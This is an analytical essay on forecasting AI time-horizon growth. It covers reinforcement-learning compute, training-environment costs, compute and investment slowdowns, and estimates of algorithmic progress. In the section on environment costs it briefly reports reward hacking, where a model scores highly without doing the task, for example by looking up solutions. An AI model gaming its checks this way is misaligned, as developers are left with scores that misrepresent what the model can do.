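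Each score takes more compute when tasks are longer. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) estimates that a typical attempt at a frontier training task takes about 100,000 tokens, and forecasts about 500,000 a year later. Chips also work less efficiently in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because much of the work is generating text. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that developers get 5% to 20% of a chip's theoretical capacity in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining.

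This means that the end of the catch-up phase limits agent training especially severely. The calculations here assume that training tasks lengthen as fast as horizons do, and that the compute for one attempt is proportional to the length of the task. If horizons double every seven months, tasks become 3.3 times as long each year. While reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold a year, developers can triple the number of attempts each year. Once compute growth slows to fourfold a year, they can increase attempts by only about 20% a year. If horizons doubled every three and a half months with the same fourfold growth in compute, tasks would become almost 11 times as long each year, and the number of attempts would have to fall by more than 60% a year.

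Better scoring helps a little. Scoring several intermediate steps helped as much as making 1.4 to 2.1 times as many attempts in a study by He and colleagues, which offsets at most about one doubling of task length. There is also some evidence that extra compute is no less useful on long tasks. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Hilton and colleagues that longer tasks change the coefficient of the scaling relationship but not its exponent. A longer task would then need more compute to reach a given performance, but each doubling of compute would help by the same proportion as on a short one.

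### What training environments cost

Barber and Denain gathered information for Epoch AI from 18 people at AI developers and at companies that build training environments. They report these prices, taking the one for website copies from the research firm SemiAnalysis:

| Item | Typical price |
| --- | --- |
| One task with its checker | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Working copy of a website | about $20,000 |
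| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supply contract | often six or seven figures per quarter |

Exclusive rights to a training environment cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights. More than 35 companies sell environments, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*.

These sums are small compared with spending on compute. Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a news report cited by Barber and Denain, while OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion. Training on a task can also cost more than buying it. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, so the compute costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a developer uses the task in five runs.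 They conclude that developers should pay a few thousand dollars for a good task rather than waste compute on cheap ones. Their company, Mechanize, builds such tasks, so it benefits if developers follow this advice.

Quality is harder to increase by spending more money. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. They worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for instance by looking up the solution. Builders have to revise a task's checker many times to prevent this. They also have to find tasks of the right difficulty, and several interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of attempts.

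Longer tasks are likely to cost more, partly because someone has to check that they are possible. One way is to have a second person solve each task independently. At $100 an hour, this costs $100 for a one-hour task and $16,700 for a one-month task. For a million tasks, it would cost $100 million if they each took an hour and $16.7 billion if they each took a month.

Software can generate environments and tasks much more cheaply, so He and colleagues consider the supply practically unlimited. But they also found that training results collapse when a developer mixes in more than about 9.4 generated environments for every real one, or 3.4 generated tasks for every real task. Developers therefore still need real environments.

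### Successive gains and the results of 2026

Even if the gains from reinforcement learning run out, another kind of training may begin its own catch-up phase. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that steady trends in AI consist of many separate advances, which often seem like breakthroughs to the people working on them. On this view, better environments help sustain the trend, so they are no reason to expect faster growth. Growth also need not slow when one method stops producing gains, as long as developers have other promising methods.

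A series of one-time gains can raise the growth rate if the gains come often enough. An extra eightfold gain every 21 months would halve a seven-month doubling time for as long as the series lasted, while one such gain every ten years would cut it only to six months. In an essay, Redwood Research guesses that breakthroughs that massively break the trend come about once a decade. It does not count reinforcement learning among them, although reinforcement learning probably made progress in 2025 somewhat faster than the trend.

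The results of 2026 are harder to explain as a quick catch-up. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. A later Epoch AI analysis finds steady growth of 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning.

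The best score rose by 13.4 points in the 11 months to GPT-5 in August 2025 and by another 12.5 points in the ten months to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods. If reinforcement learning compute had kept growing tenfold every four months, it would have caught up well before June 2026, and the score should have risen more slowly in the second period.

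The index does not measure time horizons, and a slower catch-up could still be under way. Other inputs, such as better data and algorithms, may also have made up for slower growth in reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI suggested in 2025 that these two might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models. If so, the end of the catch-up phase would slow progress much less than the compute figures imply.

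## The case that slower growth in compute will slow the trend

Once the compute used for reinforcement learning has caught up with that used for pretraining, it can grow only as fast as a developer's total compute. Growth in that total may also slow. Total compute has grown exponentially alongside time horizons since 2019, and sustaining that growth now costs the largest developers tens of billions of dollars a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of time horizons.

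### How the model works

The model starts by treating the time horizon as a function of effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Whitfill and colleagues model the 50% horizon in minutes, Y, as a function F of effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. They assume only that F is smooth, so it has a slope at every point.

Another equation describes how algorithms improve:

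dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which A rises, and E is experiment compute. The exponent λ sets how much adding experiment compute raises that speed. If λ is 0.5, developers need four times as much experiment compute to double the speed. The exponent β, which is unrelated to the β in METR's success curve, sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. Because β is greater than zero, a constant amount of experiment compute produces smaller percentage gains as A rises.

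To keep A growing at a steady rate, developers therefore have to keep increasing E. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ / A^β, which stays constant only if

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

Growth rates are measured in doublings, so fourfold growth a year is twice as fast as twofold growth. If the growth rate of experiment compute changes, A's growth rate moves towards its new value with a half-life of months. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition and the delay between buying chips and releasing a model.

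They also assume that training and experiments take constant shares of a developer's research compute. C and E then grow at the same rate, g, and the equations combine into

growth rate of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g

The elasticity ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. The 1 inside the brackets represents the direct effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the effect that running more experiments has on algorithms.

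The equations allow ε to vary, but Whitfill and colleagues infer from the historical record that it is constant. Horizons and compute each grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, which is possible in this model only if ε was steady too. F must then be a power law, so every tenfold increase in effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor. That factor is 2.8 at their estimated ε of 0.454.

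They set λ/β to 0.95, an earlier estimate for OpenAI, which makes the whole multiplier 0.454 × 1.95 = 0.89. Fourfold yearly growth in compute then produces 3.4-fold yearly growth in horizons, the pace that Kwa and colleagues measured.

Suppose the growth rate of compute halves, from fourfold a year to twofold. The growth rate of horizons then halves too, from 3.4-fold a year to 1.84-fold (the square root of 3.4), and the doubling time rises from 207 days to 414. Over four years, horizons become 12 times as long instead of 134 times.

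### A model without researchers

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the only limit on research, so their equation for algorithmic progress has no term for researchers, human or AI. This assumption rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms, those algorithms produce more capable AI systems, and progress accelerates without more chips. They acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecasts hold only until such a feedback loop begins, if it ever does.

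An appendix adds human researchers to the model, with a weight of 0.67 on labour and 0.33 on experiment compute, and assumes that OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth rate of compute then slows the growth of horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. Labour makes so little difference, despite its large weight, because staff grows much more slowly than compute. If AI systems did the researchers' work, labour could grow far faster, and its effect would no longer be small.

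### The test on Llama and Qwen

The historical record alone cannot show that compute drives time horizons, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have growth rates in a constant ratio, whether or not one causes the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at models that differ in compute but not in algorithms.

Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 are families of language models, each trained in several sizes with nearly the same method. If ε is constant, plotting the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. The researchers measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from scores on other benchmarks.

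The researchers fitted a single slope to the resulting 30 data points but let each combination of family and benchmark start at its own level. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

Among the models trained with the most compute, extra compute lengthened horizons less. One possible reason is that Meta trained the Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have trained a model to predict text equally well, given the best balance between size and data. This raised R² to 0.949. A curve that was free to flatten did so, and fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972.

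The relationship is close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive, however, because it comes from only two model families. Both also date from 2024, before developers greatly expanded agent training, so the slope may differ for current models.

The test also covers only ε, the direct effect of larger training runs, which accounts for about half of the growth in horizons in the model. The other half comes from better algorithms, and the two families provide no evidence that algorithms improve more slowly when experiment compute grows more slowly. If algorithms kept improving about 3.5-fold a year, the rate the researchers derive from their data, halving the growth rate of training compute would lengthen the doubling time to about 280 days, instead of 414.

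### The forecast

Whitfill and colleagues forecast the growth rate of time horizons by multiplying the future growth rate of compute by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth. They reconstructed OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute since 2018, partly from its tax filings, and left out the compute that serves customers. For the years to 2030, they used OpenAI's projection, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys would keep growing at its historical rate, and that compute would keep growing after 2030 at the same rate as in the projection's last year.

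On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. One-month horizons at 50% success arrive in 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

A simplified calculation shows why the delay is longer for the time horizon at 80% success than at 50%. If horizon growth falls to a third of its old rate two years before the 50% horizon would have reached one month, those two years of progress take six, a delay of four years. The 80% horizon is about five times shorter, so on the old trend it would have reached one month 16 months later. It therefore has 3.3 years of progress left when growth slows, which takes ten years at the slower rate, a delay of almost seven years.

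A fall in compute growth to a third of its rate is severe, close to what would happen if OpenAI's spending stopped growing and only its chips improved. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023. With flat spending, compute would therefore grow about 1.5-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale is slightly less than a third of the rate of fourfold annual growth. Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative.

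The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data would make the delays longer. Replacing the power law with a curve that flattens delays one-week horizons at 50% by seven years rather than two, because each doubling of the horizon takes more compute than the one before. Whitfill and colleagues regard their main delays as a lower bound if returns to compute diminish, and as an upper bound if returns increase.

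### Longer lead times

The model takes the slowdown in compute as given. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI offered a reason to expect one, which is that larger investments take longer to build:

| What limits the developer | Size of investment | Lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Renting chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
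| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times, although it also considers four months plausible. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

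Growth in compute will slow if investors wait to see what one round of investment earns before they pay for the next. Epoch AI thinks investors will wait, because a thousandfold increase in compute costs at least a thousand times as much and the returns are very uncertain. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Long lead times alone do not slow growth, because a company that orders its data centres three years ahead can still quadruple its compute every year.

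Some companies have built faster than the table suggests. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But Epoch AI's figure for gigawatt-scale data centres in November 2026 was 2.1 years, in line with its earlier estimate.

### Chips, memory and power

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Part of this growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI says developers have extended 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI also says that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow 3.6-fold a year.

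The supply of chips grows more slowly than that. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, rather than the supply of processors themselves.

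The leading developers have so far increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of the chip industry's output. OpenAI ended 2023 with 0.2 gigawatts of data centre capacity, 2024 with 0.6 and 2025 with 1.9. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, faster than its capacity in gigawatts, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The world's stock of AI compute only tripled in 2025.

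As with reinforcement learning, a share of compute can't grow past 100%. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

From then on, compute can grow only as fast as chip production allows. With the multiplier of 0.89 from Whitfill and colleagues, time horizons would double every 260 days if compute grew threefold a year, and every 312 days if it grew 2.5-fold. Either would be a real slowdown, but a much milder one than they forecast.

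Plans for the largest data centers also suggest that growth in compute may slow. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In November 2026, Colossus 2 held the record, with the equivalent of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Another 14 months at that pace would bring the record to 6 million in January 2028. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have 3.7 million by then. But another site may be larger, and a developer can spread a training run over several sites.

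*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on an online forum, predicts a much sharper change. It argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so an increase that took about six years will take 20 to 25. In the model, that means a doubling time of around two years.

### Money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta build much of the computing capacity that AI developers use. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by the four companies in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, not because it was short of money.

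Large technology companies have begun to spend more cash than they bring in. Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times. Four large technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than the cash they bring in.

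If that estimate covers the same four companies, spending would grow about 60% in 2027. With better chips, this would buy about 2.4 times as much new computing power as in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, capital spending would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth. With spending at perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, it considers that pace feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

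None of this has slowed the developers yet. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute. Delays to chips and data centres are therefore more likely than a lack of finance to cause a slowdown in the next year or two.

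### What OpenAI's larger plans change

The spending projection behind the 2033 forecast is out of date. In September 2025, a headline in The Information put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported the higher figure in July. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) describes a July presentation that gives $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan warns that this total includes infrastructure, so part of the increase may come from a change in definition.

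In the model, the growth rate of spending matters more than the total. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. With that figure as the starting point, each total implies an average growth rate over the following four years. The table assumes that chips keep improving by 49% a year, that research keeps its share of OpenAI's compute, and that the multiplier stays at 0.89.

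| Planned spending, 2026 to 2030 | Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Doubling time of horizons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $600 billion | 1.45-fold | 2.2-fold | 370 days |
| $750 billion | 1.57-fold | 2.3-fold | 335 days |
| $856 billion | 1.65-fold | 2.5-fold | 320 days |

Even the largest plan would slow the trend, because OpenAI cannot keep tripling its spending every year. But the delay is much shorter than in the original forecast. If the old trend would have reached one-month horizons at the end of 2029, and growth slows at the end of 2026 to the rates in the table, one-month horizons arrive in mid-2031 under the largest plan and in spring 2032 under the smallest.

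OpenAI may not carry out the plan. The plan assumes revenue of $350 billion in 2030, almost ten times the 2026 figure, and still leaves OpenAI $278 billion short over the five years. But CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. That is faster growth than the plan needs on average. Partners also finance much of the construction.

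### Shifting compute into training

Developers can change how they split compute between training and experiments, although it is convenient to assume constant shares. Final training runs use a minority of research compute, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Whitfill and colleagues put training at a tenth of the total in one calculation. In its essay on lead times, Epoch AI expected that developers could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another one to two years by giving training a larger share.

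Moving compute from experiments to training brings a limited gain. If training's share rises from 10% to 40%, training compute quadruples, but experiment compute falls by a third, which eventually makes algorithms worse than they would have been. With the paper's values, horizons end up 1.6 times as long as they would without the shift, which is four and a half months of progress at the old rate. The gain happens once and doesn't raise the long-run growth rate, so it can hide a slowdown for a while but not prevent it.

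### Horizons have outgrown compute

The most serious problem for the model is that horizons have recently grown much faster than it predicts. In January 2026, METR noted that they had increased about sixfold in the nine months since its original paper. That is 11-fold a year, or a doubling every three and a half months. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025, as it had in 2024, and the model predicts that fourfold growth in compute will produce 3.4-fold growth in horizons. The forecast assumes a constant ratio between the growth rates of horizons and compute, but that ratio had nearly doubled.

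If the higher ratio lasts, slower compute growth would still slow horizon growth. Under OpenAI's $856 billion plan, the doubling time would rise from three and a half months to a little over five, which is still shorter than the earlier seven months. If the extra growth was a one-time gain from agent training, the ratio should return to its old value. Horizon growth would then slow once when that gain runs out and again when compute growth falls, and the doubling time would reach ten and a half months.

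## The case that better algorithms can make up for slower compute growth

In 2025, time horizons grew much faster than growth in compute can explain. Better algorithms are one possible reason, because they let developers train a more capable model with the same compute. They could also keep horizons growing at the old pace after compute growth slows, but only if algorithms improve faster than before, because past algorithmic progress already contributed to that pace.

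### How much faster algorithms would have to improve

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. If compute growth falls to twofold, algorithms have to improve sixfold a year to keep effective compute growing at the same pace. On a logarithmic scale, that is 63% faster than threefold. If compute stops growing, they have to improve twelvefold a year.

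*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar figure from different factors. It multiplies yearly growth of 1.5-fold in computing power per dollar, 2.5-fold in investment and threefold in algorithmic progress to get about 11, which it rounds down to ten. If investment stopped growing, algorithms would have to improve 7.5-fold a year to keep the product at about 11.

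Even if algorithmic progress doesn't speed up, it reduces the effect of slower compute growth on time horizons. In the table's scenario, horizons double every seven months while compute grows fourfold a year. Compute growth then falls to twofold a year, while algorithms keep improving at the same pace as before.

| Yearly algorithmic progress | Effective compute growth, before and after | Doubling time after the slowdown | Algorithmic progress needed to prevent it |
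| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | 12-fold, then 6-fold | 9.7 months | 6-fold |
| 6-fold | 24-fold, then 12-fold | 9.0 months | 12-fold |
| 16-fold | 64-fold, then 32-fold | 8.4 months | 32-fold |

A slowdown in compute growth matters less if algorithms contributed more to past growth. But if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the doubling time rises to 14 months in every row.

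### What algorithmic progress includes

On a chart of capability against the logarithm of training compute, models of different sizes trained with the same method form a rising line. A better method shifts the line left, and the size of the shift is the algorithmic gain. Any change in how developers train a model can shift the line this way.

Some algorithmic improvements change the network's architecture, or structure. The most important was the move from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, to the transformer, which became the standard architecture for language models after 2017. Other improvements change the training method, for example the rule for adjusting parameters or the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

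Better data also contributes. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that it may account for most of the gains, and therefore uses the term "software progress". Developers now filter web text heavily and add text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first.

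Gains after pretraining can be large. In Epoch AI's collection of estimates, a single new method is usually worth 5 to 30 times as much training compute, and early reasoning models' gains on science and mathematics benchmarks were worth about 10 times as much. The latter figure excludes the extra compute that reasoning models use for each answer. Developers publish little about the compute they use after pretraining, so most estimates of yearly progress include only part of these gains.

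### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the usual reference for the historical rate of algorithmic progress. It covers only pretraining, for models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), it found that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, which most writers round to three. The 2024 paper's statistical model treats all developers as equally efficient at any given time. That assumption is clearly false, and according to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that it could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

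Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this model, k is how much capability rises with the log of compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Within a family of models that share a training method, b is constant, so the slope of capability against log compute gives k. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. With this value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This result depends heavily on k. Using k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a factor of four, while using k from the Llama 3.1 models gives a factor of twenty.

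These figures provide the most optimistic argument that better algorithms can offset slower compute growth. The best capability score rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms supplied 0.297 of those units, a little over half. Ho and colleagues also found that time horizons grow roughly as e^(3.69 × capability). With compute held fixed, a gain of 0.297 units a year would therefore triple the horizon every year, doubling it every 7.6 months. Algorithms alone would then almost sustain METR's original trend. But the plausible range for the yearly gain is 0.1 to 0.5 units, which gives doubling times from 22 months down to 4.5 months. The calculation also assumes that algorithms would have improved just as fast without growing compute.

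Whitfill and colleagues instead started from the growth in METR's time horizons. They used their Llama and Qwen data to calculate how much growth in effective compute this required, then subtracted the growth in training compute. The remainder, their estimate of algorithmic progress, was 3.5-fold a year.

The highest estimates of algorithmic progress measure how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* in 2025. It tracks the smallest amount of compute that has sufficed to reach a given score on a benchmark index. The median across score levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60.

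| Method | Models from | Yearly gain | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statistical model of pretraining | 2012 to 2023 | about 3-fold | 1.8- to 6.4-fold |
| Growth in METR's horizons minus growth in compute | 2019 to 2025 | 3.5-fold | 2- to 37-fold |
| Combined benchmarks with a slope from Llama models | 2023 to 2025 for most leading models | 6-fold | 1- to 50-fold |
| Least compute for a given benchmark score | 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2- to 200-fold, around a best guess of 20 |

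Estimates of algorithmic progress from 2026 still differ widely. Epoch AI puts it at about tenfold a year, including gains after pretraining, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold, while *The Closing Window* (2026), published in August, cites a range from three- to sixtyfold. In September, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) still used threefold for its main calculation. It also reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

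Falling prices for running models support an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study that removed the effect of cheaper hardware from these prices and found that the compute that openly available models needed for the same score fell by about two-thirds each year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the yearly gain was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

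### Catching up and pushing the frontier

Researchers can measure catch-up using only the release dates, scores and training compute of real models. Progress at the frontier is harder to measure. To work out how much algorithms have improved since 2020, researchers have to estimate how capable a model trained with today's compute and 2020 methods would be, because no one has trained one.

Catching up is also easier because, once a strong model exists, developers can train smaller ones on its output (distillation), and competitors know the capability is within reach. Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the cost of existing capabilities but doesn't let the largest training runs reach new ones. The part of the 16- to 60-fold gain that comes from distillation therefore can't compensate for slower compute growth at the frontier.

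An inefficient model can inflate the catch-up figure further. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Over a year, that rate would give a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. In the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, explained the high result. Without them, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, so the critic withdrew the objection. The results still vary erratically between score levels, from twofold at one level to 30,000-fold at a neighbouring one. But the critic's own forecast for the following year implied a catch-up rate of 13-fold, also far above threefold.

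Historical estimates also depend on the capability chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that an easy threshold makes algorithms look less important, because early methods could reach it with a little more compute. Early methods might have needed almost unlimited compute to reach a hard threshold, so algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress. Matching GPT-2 is an easy threshold by current standards, so the 2.5-fold yearly gain on that measure may understate algorithmic progress for the best models.

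Some evidence suggests that algorithmic progress at the frontier is much slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that frontier training compute grew almost 5,000-fold over the period studied, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers made training 7.5 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, shared algorithms supplied only about a fifth of the combined growth. If that share is right, halving compute growth would lengthen a seven-month doubling time to almost 12 months, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate. But the share excludes methods that individual developers keep to themselves, and the compute needed for the same capability differed between developers by up to 61-fold.

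### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that algorithms and compute are not separate sources of growth, although all the calculations so far treat them that way. The researchers tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the 2024 estimate implies for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers removed innovations from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most innovations saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the individual gains, including the change from LSTM to transformer, gave a total of 21.7-fold, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold because the innovations partly overlap. Including published estimates for changes they did not test, such as better data, brought the total to 76-fold, which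 left a gap of almost 300-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage in compute efficiency grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a low level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, they estimated that the move to transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A better rule for balancing model size and data, which researchers at DeepMind published in 2022, gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale. Innovations that help equally at every scale added only 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

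On this account, much of the apparently steady stream of discoveries came from using two discoveries with ever more compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the advantage of modern transformers over an LSTM grows by 63% a year while compute grows 4.1-fold, which implies that the advantage rises as the 0.35th power of compute. If compute only doubled each year, the advantage would grow by 27%, and if compute stayed constant, so would the advantage. The same series of models has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so by that measure there is no yearly progress even while compute grows.

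This makes it much harder for better algorithms to make up for slower compute growth. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and 88% of that gain depends on compute in this way. If compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, algorithmic progress falls to 1.85-fold, and effective compute grows 3.7-fold a year instead of twelvefold. The doubling time of horizons rises from seven months to 13, compared with 9.7 if algorithms kept their pace. To prevent any slowdown, the gains that don't depend on compute would have to rise from 1.14-fold a year to 3.7-fold, about ten times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

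The result is close to that of the proportional model, but for a different reason. In that model, algorithmic progress slows because developers have less compute for experiments, whereas here the algorithms they already have gain value more slowly. Slower compute growth could also make new algorithms harder to discover, because a method that helps only in large training runs may look unremarkable in a small trial.

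The evidence for scale dependence comes from very small models. The largest LSTM had about 20 million parameters, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is 25% smaller or larger. Their study covers innovations only up to 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and experiments with better data. In a different comparison, *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes only about 20% of the total gain to the transformer, but says the architecture may have made it easier to use more compute productively.

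Better data may be an alternative explanation. A developer who improves a model by building better training tasks may not need a larger training run. Epoch AI thinks both explanations are partly right and that neither clearly accounts for the whole gain. Better data could also help more at larger scale, in which case the two explanations overlap.

### The fast growth of 2024 and 2025

*METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 online essay, argues from the recent record that progress depends less on compute than earlier work suggested. It calculates that two years of roughly tenfold yearly growth made horizons about ten times as long as the old trend would have, while compute grew no faster than before.

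With Whitfill and colleagues' elasticity of 0.454, effective compute has to grow 160-fold a year for horizons to grow tenfold. Training compute grew fourfold, so other factors must have contributed 40-fold growth, compared with 3.7-fold when horizons grew 3.4-fold a year. The 40-fold figure is very rough, because it extends a slope from 2024 models to newer ones and counts longer reasoning as an improvement in algorithms. Even so, scale was growing no faster than before, so it is hard to explain the increase by old algorithms becoming more valuable at larger scale.

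Occasional gains of this kind could offset a large slowdown in compute growth. If compute grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, effective compute falls behind its earlier trend by a further factor of two each year. A tenfold gain, like the one from early reasoning models, makes up for 3.3 years of that loss. If most other algorithmic gains depend on scale, the yearly loss is 3.2-fold, and the same gain makes up for only two years. Developers would therefore need a discovery as valuable as reasoning every two or three years, on top of their usual progress.

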